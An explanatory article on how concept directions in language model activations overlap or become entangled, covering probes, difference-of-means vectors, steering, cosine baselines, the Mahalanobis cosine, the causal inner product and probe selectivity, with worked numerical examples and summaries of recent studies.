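# Entanglement of Concepts in the Linear Directions of Language Models

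## What is a concept direction, and when do two concepts share one?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent one concept, such as truth, sentiment or refusal. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along the direction to judge whether the concept is present, and they push activations along it to change what the model writes. Either use can bring in a second concept. For example, a truth score may also rise for sentences that are merely probable, and a push towards brevity can make a model sound less expert. This is usually called entanglement, though the literature uses the word for several different things.

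A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, typically several thousand numbers long. Each of the model's layers in turn reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back. The vector after a given layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). This running sum is called the residual stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out.

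### From word embeddings to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea of a concept direction is older than the transformer. Word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, allow arithmetic in which "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that "man" minus "woman" also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker" in a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. They took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. When they projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The positions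 correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was.

Gender also appeared along directions unrelated to it by definition. On the line from "football" to "softball", the occupations nearest to softball included receptionist, registered nurse and waitress, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. To correct this, they subtracted the component along that direction from each gender-neutral word, but kept it in words such as "queen". Gender and profession have since been the standard example of entangled directions.

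In research on language models, this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase, and count two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features and is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version covers only some features, and hardly any result could refute it, since researchers can always treat a concept that fails the test as an exception.

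Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes such a claim to name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset. The choice of concept alone can determine the outcome. In a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguishing black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while those distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%.

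In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings of "linear". The first is that all word pairs that differ in a concept differ along a common direction. The second is that a linear function of the activation measures the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They define a concept as any factor that can vary in isolation, and call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

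### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest way to compute a concept direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average activation of texts without it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the texts come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever both members of a pair share.

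A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from the activation. It draws a flat boundary between the two groups, and its weight vector, which is perpendicular to that boundary, serves as the direction. The Fisher discriminant, a probe with a closed formula, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how activations spread among texts with the same label. This turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

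A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name the features from the texts that activate them. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. Each SAE feature has one vector for detecting it and another for adding it to the reconstructed activation.

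Reading a concept means taking the dot product of the activation h with the direction d, which gives a score. Steering replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. Erasure subtracts the part of h that lies along d. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies both steering and erasure to the direction that separates one human language from another, and compares the results with those from random vectors of the same length to check that the effect comes from the direction and not just from disturbing the activation.

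A single concept can have one good direction for reading and another for steering, which complicates the question of whether two concepts share a direction. Researchers often use the same vector for both tasks, and Sadeghi and Becker tested whether they should. In three models, they built a family of directions running from a Fisher-type probe to the difference of means, and compared the directions at equal disturbance to unrelated text. For reading truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. But when steering truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction in between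 did better than either, though that advantage shrank or vanished once the texts for reading and steering matched.

### Three senses of entanglement

Geometric overlap means that two concept directions are not perpendicular, which can be checked without running the model. Informational entanglement means that the score along one concept's direction depends on another concept even when the first is held fixed. For example, two equally true statements might receive different truth scores because one is cheerful and the other gloomy. Causal entanglement means that steering one concept also changes another, which only an intervention can show.

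A small example keeps them apart. Take a space of two dimensions and two concepts, A and B. The model writes A along a = (1, 0) and B along b = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6, so they overlap heavily. An activation with x units of A and y units of B is

h = x·a + y·b = (x + 0.6y, 0.8y).

Real activations may not be exact sums, but the form has some theoretical support. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives that next-token prediction training produces representations that are approximately a linear mixture of terms, each belonging to one concept.

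The obvious way to read A is to project h on a, and the result is x + 0.6y. If A stays fixed and B rises by one unit, the score goes up by 0.6, which is informational entanglement. Now read the same activation with r = (1, −0.75):

r·h = (x + 0.6y) − 0.75 × 0.8y = x.

This reading returns exactly x because r is perpendicular to b, so nothing the model writes along b can change the score. Similarly, the reading vector s = (0, 1.25) returns exactly y for B. Both readings of A used the same activation, and only the reading vector changed. Overlap between a and b therefore does not prove that the representation mixes the two concepts, because the result depends on the reading vector.

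An ordinary probe will find r. If B varies freely among texts with the same value of A, the spread along b is large, and the Fisher discriminant tilts away from b, to (1, −0.75). In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this geometry, with truth in place of A, as a weakness of logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, because the probe tilts away from the direction the model uses to represent truth. The tilt is an error if the goal is to find that direction, but a useful correction if the goal is to score truth accurately on similar data. Marks and Tegmark apply the same correction to their own difference-of-means probe when the test data resemble the training data.

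The difference of means recovers a only if B is equally common in both groups of texts. Suppose B is present in 80% of the texts with A and in 20% of those without. The difference of means is then a + 0.6b, or (1.36, 0.48), which leans towards b, as it would even if a and b were perpendicular. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) warn of this contamination by factors that happen to occur together in the dataset.

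Steering by adding t units of a to the activation gives (x + t)·a + y·b, which raises the amount of A and leaves the amount of B unchanged, even though a and b overlap. Adding the probe vector r, which reads A without error, raises A but also lowers B, because r equals 1.5625a − 0.9375b. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch", since a probe measures activations and is not itself a change to one.

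### Are directions that are not perpendicular entangled?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the common account, in which feature directions are entangled if they are not orthogonal. A change along one direction then also changes the other, and independent control is possible only when their dot product is zero. Braun uses gender and profession as an example.

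The statement is correct given Braun's choice, made just before it, to measure a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's own direction. In the example, the strength of B is then h·b = 0.6x + y, so a push of one unit along a raises it by 0.6. If the strength of B is instead defined as y, the amount of b that the activation contains, the same push leaves it unchanged. In practice, steering along a affects B if the later layers read B with b but not if they read it with s, and the angle between a and b does not determine which they use.

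Perpendicular directions don't guarantee separate scores either. The vectors a and s are perpendicular, but projecting onto a still mixes B into the score for A. Someone who found the direction for A by difference of means and the direction for B with a probe would compute a cosine of zero and could wrongly conclude that the score for A didn't depend on B.

Park and colleagues prove that, in the last layer of a language model, the steering vector of one concept must be perpendicular to the reading vector of every concept causally separable from it. Both concepts in the example meet this condition, since a·s = 0 and b·r = 0. People usually test for perpendicularity by taking the cosine between two vectors of the same kind, whereas this condition compares a steering vector with a reading vector.

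Another problem with the cosine is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. If we stretched the plane until a and b were at right angles and adjusted the reading vectors to match, the cosine would become zero but every score would stay the same. Park and colleagues show that training leaves this choice open in the last layer, because the objective depends on the vectors only through the next-token probabilities, which an invertible linear change of coordinates preserves. Lee and colleagues caution that such proofs do not carry over to the middle layers, where most experiments take place.

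Overlap still makes readings noisier. The exact reading vector r has length 1.25, so it amplifies random noise in the activation 1.25 times as much as a does. At a cosine of 0.95 the factor would be 3.2, and the noise could make an exact reading useless in practice. Exact readings also require enough dimensions. If a third concept had its own direction in the same plane, only the zero vector would be perpendicular to both of the other directions, so exact readings of all three would be impossible. Language models may well have this problem if they store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

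In real models too, the cosine between two concept directions is a poor guide to whether the concepts are causally entangled. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along difference-of-means directions for about 50 behaviours each and scored the output on 67. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The cosine between the directions explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects, and the best of five other similarity measures reached 23%. This is partly because cosine is symmetric and side effects are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the output more open about uncertainty, while steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this.

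Informational entanglement can exist without causal entanglement, because a model may not use everything a probe can find. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes this point in its review of probing and cites the standard test, which is to erase the direction and see whether the model's performance changes. If the score along a truth direction also varies with sentiment, but no later layer uses that direction, the mixture affects the researcher's measurement but not the model's output.

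### What a claim of modularity asserts

A modular, or disentangled, representation is one in which each concept can be read and changed without reading or changing the others. In the example's terms, every concept needs a reading vector whose output does not depend on the other concepts, and a steering vector that does not change the output of the other concepts' reading vectors. Accurate probes for every concept are not enough to show that a representation is modular, and the directions do not have to be perpendicular.

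Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure how well a subspace isolates a concept. They find a subspace for one concept and train classifiers on the parts of the representation inside and outside it. "Purity" is high if a classifier inside the subspace fails to predict a second concept, and "interference" is low if the second concept remains predictable after they erase the subspace. "Retention" measures whether the subspace holds all the linearly decodable information about its own concept, and "leakage" measures how much of that information remains outside.

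They tested this on gender and profession, the pair from the word-embedding work, using short biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer. Logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed for erasure, both found subspaces that held all the gender information available to a linear classifier. Almost none of that information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but plenty remained outside the one from logistic regression. A linear classifier could therefore read gender in full from more than one subspace. A claim about how "the" gender subspace relates to profession may be true of one subspace and false of another.

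How much modularity a study finds also depends on which transformations of the activations are permitted, so a claim of modularity means little without specifying them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models, and tested whether each subspace could be used to pick out the one matching sentence among 70 distractors. When the method could only sort the existing coordinates into two groups, the right sentence ranked first 33% of the time in one subspace and 16% in the other. When it could rotate the space beforehand, the figures rose to 85% and 67%. The study later allows any invertible linear map. Under that rule, any two directions that are not parallel would count as perfectly modular, including the vectors a and b of the example.

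Some recent claims do not involve geometry. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports steering vectors whose effects on the generated text fall into clearly separate clusters of meaning, but it explicitly does not argue that the vectors are orthogonal. Its claim is only about causal entanglement, which only steering experiments can test.

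## How is overlap between directions measured, and against what baseline?

The usual measure of overlap between two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| and |v| are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A value of 0.1 may be large or negligible, depending on what unrelated directions would produce.

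### Random vectors as a baseline

In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors u and v are almost always close to perpendicular. If we scale both to length 1 and rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, their cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.014. A cosine beyond ±0.05 would occur by chance in only about two pairs in 10,000.

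Real concept directions behave differently. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studies whether models detect vectors added to their activations, computed directions in this model for 500 words, such as "bread" and "justice". Each direction is the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, minus the average activation for 100 other nouns. The cosines between pairs of these directions had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281.

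The mean cosine is consistent with independent directions, but the spread is about twenty times that of random vectors. If the cosines follow a bell curve, only about one pair in nine falls within ±0.04, where almost all random pairs would fall. Random vectors would overlap this much in a space of about 13 dimensions. Positive and negative cosines cancel in the mean, so the average squared cosine is a better summary of overlap in a large set.

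Much of the overlap lies along one axis. The direction along which the 500 vectors vary most accounts for 18.4% of their variance, compared with about 0.3% for 500 random vectors. This direction almost coincides (cosine 0.97) with one that promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Prompts about concrete objects score high along that second direction, and prompts about abstract concepts score low. Two words can therefore have a positive cosine just because both name something concrete.

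Uniformly random vectors are a weak baseline because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that the activations they study have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Random vectors with that spread would typically have cosines of 0.1 or more, compared with 0.011 for uniformly random vectors. A cosine of 0.1 between two concept directions may therefore reflect the overall spread of the activations rather than any relation between the concepts.

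The same caution applies to erasure. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared erasing a concept direction with erasing random directions for 472 combinations of concept and model. Erasing the concept direction removed 66.3% of the separation between the groups of texts on average, while erasing random directions removed only about 1/d, as expected by chance. This shows that the effect depends on which direction is erased, but not that the direction belongs to only one concept, because a random direction misses nearly everything the model represents.

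Estimation noise can keep the cosine well below 1 even when two directions are really the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) learned a direction for the average preference of a group of users. Directions learned from different splits of the data had a cosine of 0.86 with one another, so 0.86 is roughly the highest value to expect when comparing that direction with a second, equally noisy one.

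### How a shared baseline creates overlap

Concept directions are usually differences, and the subtraction can create overlap on its own. Suppose that the average activations for two unrelated concepts are a and b, and that the average for neutral text is n. Let all three be perpendicular and have length 1. The two concept directions are a − n and b − n, and their dot product is

(a − n) · (b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + n·n = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

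Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Since the concepts have nothing in common, this overlap comes entirely from the −n in both directions. If n is k times as long as a and b, the cosine becomes k²/(1 + k²), which is 0.2 when k = 0.5 and 0.8 when k = 2. If each concept had its own neutral set, and those sets' averages were perpendicular too, the n·n term would disappear and the cosine would be zero. Probes show a similar effect. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), probes for six non-moral concepts had a mean cosine of 0.53 when they shared one set of neutral sentences and 0.013 when each had its own matched set.

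Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured how much the choice of baseline affects the overlap between difference-of-means directions for 136 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space". The directions came from texts that a language model had written about each concept. In one 7-billion-parameter model, using texts about history, cooking and other non-mathematical subjects as the baseline gave a mean cosine of 0.80 between directions. Using generic mathematical texts still gave 0.73. Subtracting the average over all the concepts, known as centring, reduced the mean to 0.00.

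The component that centring removed promoted connectives such as "So", "Thus" and "Therefore", which are typical of mathematical derivations on any subject. With this component present, a text about one concept scored almost as high on an unrelated concept as on the first concept's parent, the more general structure that includes it. The scores distinguished parents from unrelated structures with an AUROC of 0.63 using the non-mathematical baseline and 0.90 after centring.

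However, centring by itself brings the mean cosine close to zero, because centred vectors add up to zero and their positive and negative dot products have to cancel. If the 100 baseline nouns resemble the 500 test words on average, the Gemma vectors are nearly centred. Their mean cosine of 0.032 would then be mostly a result of the subtraction, and it would be about as small no matter how strongly individual pairs overlapped.

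Centring also removes any component the concepts share. If every emotion direction contained a common component for emotional intensity, subtracting the average emotion would delete it, and the mean cosine would again be near zero. Using matched neutral texts as the baseline leaves such a component in place, so it is better for testing whether a family of concepts has one, while centring is better for finding which members are closest to each other.

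### The Mahalanobis cosine

The plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including those along which the activations barely vary and which therefore barely affect any score. The Mahalanobis cosine weights directions by how much the data vary along them:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on a chosen dataset. The numerator is the covariance between the scores u·h and v·h, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two scores. It equals the plain cosine when the activations vary equally in all directions. Unlike the plain cosine, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

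The two measures can differ widely, as the previous section's example with concepts A and B shows. The exact reading vectors were r = (1, −0.75) for A and s = (0, 1.25) for B, and their plain cosine is −0.6. Their scores are x and y, the amounts of A and B in the activation. If these amounts vary independently, the scores are uncorrelated and the Mahalanobis cosine is zero. The vectors a and s are perpendicular, so their plain cosine is zero. But their scores are x + 0.6y and y, which both include the amount of B, so their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.51 if A and B also vary equally.

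The cosine between two directions and the correlation between their scores also disagree in practice. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* learned a direction for the average user's preferences from each of two human feedback datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. The two directions had a plain cosine of 0.033, about twice the standard deviation for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but their scores had a correlation of 0.610. Judging by the cosine alone, one would have concluded that the two groups of users had unrelated preferences.

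One reason for the gap is that training hardly constrains a probe's weights in dimensions where the data barely vary. Two probes can have thousands of small, arbitrary differences in these weights and still rank texts in nearly the same order. These differences lower the plain cosine but have almost no effect on the Mahalanobis cosine.

The name is slightly misleading, because the Mahalanobis distance between two data points uses the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain that they weight by Σ because they compare probes, which transform in the opposite way to data points when the coordinates change. They also confirm that the measure predicts a probe's performance on new data much better than the plain cosine. The share of variance it explains drops from 98% to 79% when the reference direction for the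 new data is a difference of means instead of a Fisher-type probe.

The Mahalanobis cosine depends on the dataset, which is a weakness. Suppose A and B tend to occur together, so that x and y correlate at 0.5. The exact reading vectors r and s then have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5, although neither score responds to the other concept. The Mahalanobis cosine measures informational entanglement only if the two concepts vary independently in the data, so researchers need to use balanced texts or calculate the cosine separately for each value of A.

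### The causal inner product

In their 2023 paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues measure angles with a causal inner product, defined as one under which all causally separable concepts, such as gender and the choice between English and French, are perpendicular. Their theory concerns the last layer, where the model has an output vector γ for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the dot product of the final activation with γ, the more probable the token. Training does not determine the coordinates of this space, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product over any other way of measuring angles.

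Finding such an inner product directly would require accurate directions for a very large number of concepts. They avoid this with an assumption about words. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More generally, they assume that a random word's scores on two causally separable concepts are statistically independent. They draw from the vocabulary and not from ordinary text because French texts might happen to be mostly about men. If a causal inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, the assumption leads to a family of solutions, of which they use the simplest:

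⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the space (stretching and squeezing it until the output vectors vary equally in every direction) and then taking the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this inner product to the others in the family.

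In the last layer, the direction found from pairs of output vectors, such as those for "king" and "queen", can be used to read a concept. Under the theory's conditions, multiplying this direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the vector that steers the concept without changing concepts separable from it. The reading and steering vectors are the same in the whitened coordinates, so one angle between two concepts would describe their overlap for both uses.

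The inverse matrix, Cov(γ)⁻¹, is correct only for directions built from output vectors. Park and colleagues' change of coordinates multiplies activations by the square root of Cov(γ), so directions built from activations need to be weighted by Cov(γ) instead. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 27 concepts from the final activations of 17 models. On average, the directions that held half of a concept vector's squared length accounted for 93% of the output vectors' variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concept vectors therefore lie mostly in directions where the output vectors vary little, which Cov(γ)⁻¹ magnifies and Cov(γ) shrinks. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ on differences of activations could therefore give a very different angle from using Cov(γ).

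### Does perpendicularity under this measure show anything?

Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 and found that, as predicted, causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that this evidence became much weaker when critics pointed out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and that whitening makes random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability.

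Whitening, by definition, makes the output vectors vary equally in all d directions. This fixes their average squared overlap, relative to their average squared length, at 1/d, the same value as for random vectors, whatever the model has learned. Concept directions are averages of differences between these vectors, so they could still overlap if many words shared the same structure, but the vectors themselves are already as spread out as possible.

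Critics also checked a later version of the test, which applied the framework to hierarchies such as mammals within animals. They replaced the categories with nonsense ones made of unrelated objects, and the trained output vectors with random, untrained ones. The right angles appeared in both cases. They also appeared between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Since the right angles appear even with nonsense categories or untrained vectors, they can't show that the model represents concepts separately.

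A better control would change only the part of the procedure that is supposed to carry the meaning. Acharya and colleagues did this for a related task, predicting a concept's vector in one language from its vector in another. They whitened each language's space with the covariance of its own tokens, rotated one space onto the other, and measured the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors. They repeated this with fake covariance matrices that had the same variances as the real ones but assigned them to random directions. If the real directions carry causal structure, the real matrices should produce higher cosines.

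The real matrices did no better than the fake ones. Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, whitening with the real matrices beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for the fake ones (p = 0.95). Both figures are close to chance, so there was almost no benefit from whitening that the control could help explain. The experiment also tested transfer between languages, not whether separable concepts are perpendicular. It is good evidence that the causal directions don't help with this task, but it does not settle whether they describe how the model separates concepts.

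In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the causal inner product to languages. They computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages, using the output vectors of translated words, and added three non-linguistic concepts for comparison. In three models, most directions that had no language in common were nearly perpendicular. They concede that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this by itself, so they concentrate on the pairs of directions that are not perpendicular, and find that these follow known similarities between languages.

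Some of these exceptions also follow from arithmetic. The directions from English to French and from English to German are both computed by subtracting English, as in the shared-baseline example. If whitening made the three languages' average vectors perpendicular and equally long, the two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 without any linguistic similarity. Of the 378 comparisons among the 28 directions, 168 involve a shared language in this way. The two concepts in such a comparison are not causally separable, so the theory doesn't predict a right angle for them.

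The remaining comparisons are more informative. The direction from Italian to Portuguese, for example, partly separated French texts from Spanish ones, although it was built from neither language. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalization, probably because German capitalizes all nouns. Neither overlap follows from a shared baseline, and random word vectors would give no reason to expect either one. The German case also shows that a real overlap can come from spelling, even when the two concepts are unrelated in meaning.

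## Can an accurate probe for one concept also respond to another?

A probe can rank texts perfectly on its own concept and still respond to a second one. Let T be the target concept, equal to 1 in texts that have it and 0 in the rest. Let N be a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target that the score should ignore. If the target is a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service, the nuisance might be the opinion of the food. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compares two scores:

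s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1.

If α = 0.6, texts without the target score 0 or 0.6 on s₂, and texts with it score 1 or 1.6. Every positive text ranks above every negative one, so s₂ has an AUROC of 1, just like s₁. But s₂ rises by 0.6 whenever the nuisance appears, while s₁ does not change. This dependence on the nuisance is informational entanglement, and testing on more texts labelled for T would not reveal it.

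If α is greater than 1, negative texts with the nuisance N outrank positive texts without it, but such errors can be rare. Suppose N is present in 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones. Then only 10% × 10% = 1% of the positive–negative pairs are ranked wrongly, and the AUROC is still 0.99. Even a score that depended only on N would have an AUROC of 0.90.

Klein takes the remedy from psychological testing, where a measure of one trait needs "discriminant" evidence that it doesn't depend on a related trait when the measured trait is held fixed. For a probe, this means measuring selectivity, the degree to which the score responds only to its target concept.

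### How correlated texts mix two concepts

Recall that the difference of means for A leans towards b, the direction of B, when B is more common in texts with A than in the rest. The result is a score like s₂. Suppose a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and B is present in 90% of the texts with A and 10% of the rest. The difference of means is then

(a + 0.9b) − 0.1b = a + 0.8b.

This vector has length √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.28, so its cosine with b is 0.8/1.28 = 0.62, even though the two concepts' directions are at right angles in the model. An activation with x units of A and y units of B scores x + 0.8y, which is s₂ with α = 0.8. Adding B to a text therefore moves the score 80% as far as adding A does. If B were present in 70% of the texts with A and 30% of the texts without it, α would be 0.4.

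Image models show the same pattern. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of "beard" and "necktie", which have similar directions because both often appear in pictures of men.

A trained probe can correct for the correlation, but only partly if the activations are noisy. In this example the Fisher discriminant divides each component of the difference of means by the variance within the classes. B has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each class. If noise adds a variance of σ² along both directions, the probe's weight on b, relative to its weight on a, is

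0.8σ² / (0.09 + σ²).

Without noise, the weight on B is zero and the probe reads only A. The weight is 0.4 when σ = 0.3 and approaches 0.8 as the noise grows. Noise makes A harder to read, so B becomes useful evidence about A, and a probe trained for accuracy on such texts should use it.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for one concept may also use another concept, even when the second adds nothing to the probe's accuracy. The result applies to max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training texts. The proof assumes very favourable conditions, in which the probed concept has its own coordinates and these alone are enough to classify every text correctly. The probe still gives weight to the other coordinates if they predict the concept among the texts nearest the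 boundary.

An example with four texts shows why a max-margin probe for one concept can also respond to another feature. Each text has two coordinates, the first for the concept and the second for the other feature. The positive texts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, and the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies all four correctly, but every text is 1.41 from its boundary, so this is the max-margin probe. The second coordinate is misleading only for (3, −1) and (−3, 1), whose first coordinates are large enough to keep them on the correct side.

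The result also matters for ordinary probes. When there are more dimensions than training texts, logistic regression can almost always separate the classes perfectly. Without a penalty on large weights, it then converges towards the max-margin solution.

In tests on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only examples without negation words, so the classifier could not learn to rely on those words. Repeatedly erasing the directions that probes found for negation should therefore not have affected its accuracy. But its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, though not when they were uncorrelated. The "negation" probes had learned to use features that the model used to detect contradiction.

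### Probes that never saw the concept

If a probe's accuracy depends largely on correlated features, a probe trained on those features alone should do nearly as well. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 148 kinds of object. For example, they trained a standard horse probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on other images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse.

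Across the 148 objects, the second kind of probe detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard kind and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.62, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a cosine of 0.44.

The cosine probably overstates the entanglement, because the standard probe's outputs determined which images were used to train the second probe. The false positives may also share real features with the concept. A cow's legs and coat are much like a horse's, so a probe that responds to them is detecting more than the pasture.

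In a more direct second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means. The artificial look of the new images could explain some of this drop, but probably not all of it, because probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63% to 59%.

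More training images made logistic regression more accurate but barely improved the difference of means. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely moves the average, whereas logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that image. Similarly, adding more texts in the same proportions would not change the 0.8 in the a + 0.8b example.

### Rewriting only the nuisance

Klein ran the corresponding test on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance concepts. For each pair, Klein trained 70 standard probes at seven depths of each model. The probes used the difference of means, logistic regression or partial least squares, a regression method whose simplest version is the difference of means. In the main condition, 90% of the positive training texts and 10% of the negative ones contained the nuisance concept.

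The study edited texts so that only the nuisance changed. Crowd workers had already rewritten the restaurant reviews to reverse the opinion of the food. For the other pairs, a language model made the edits. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, it swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon reviews, it added or removed negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or references to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). The study kept only edits that two language models both judged to leave the target unchanged. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much the scores moved when neither concept changed.

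Klein divided the average change in score when the nuisance changed by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net response to the nuisance, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moved the score as far as changing the target class. The table gives the range of this ratio among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe, within a margin of 0.01.

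| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In Qwen, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score at least halfway to the opposite class, even though the reviewer's opinion of the service stayed the same. The occupation probes had almost perfect AUROCs, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so the smallest shifts for negation may come only from changing a few words.

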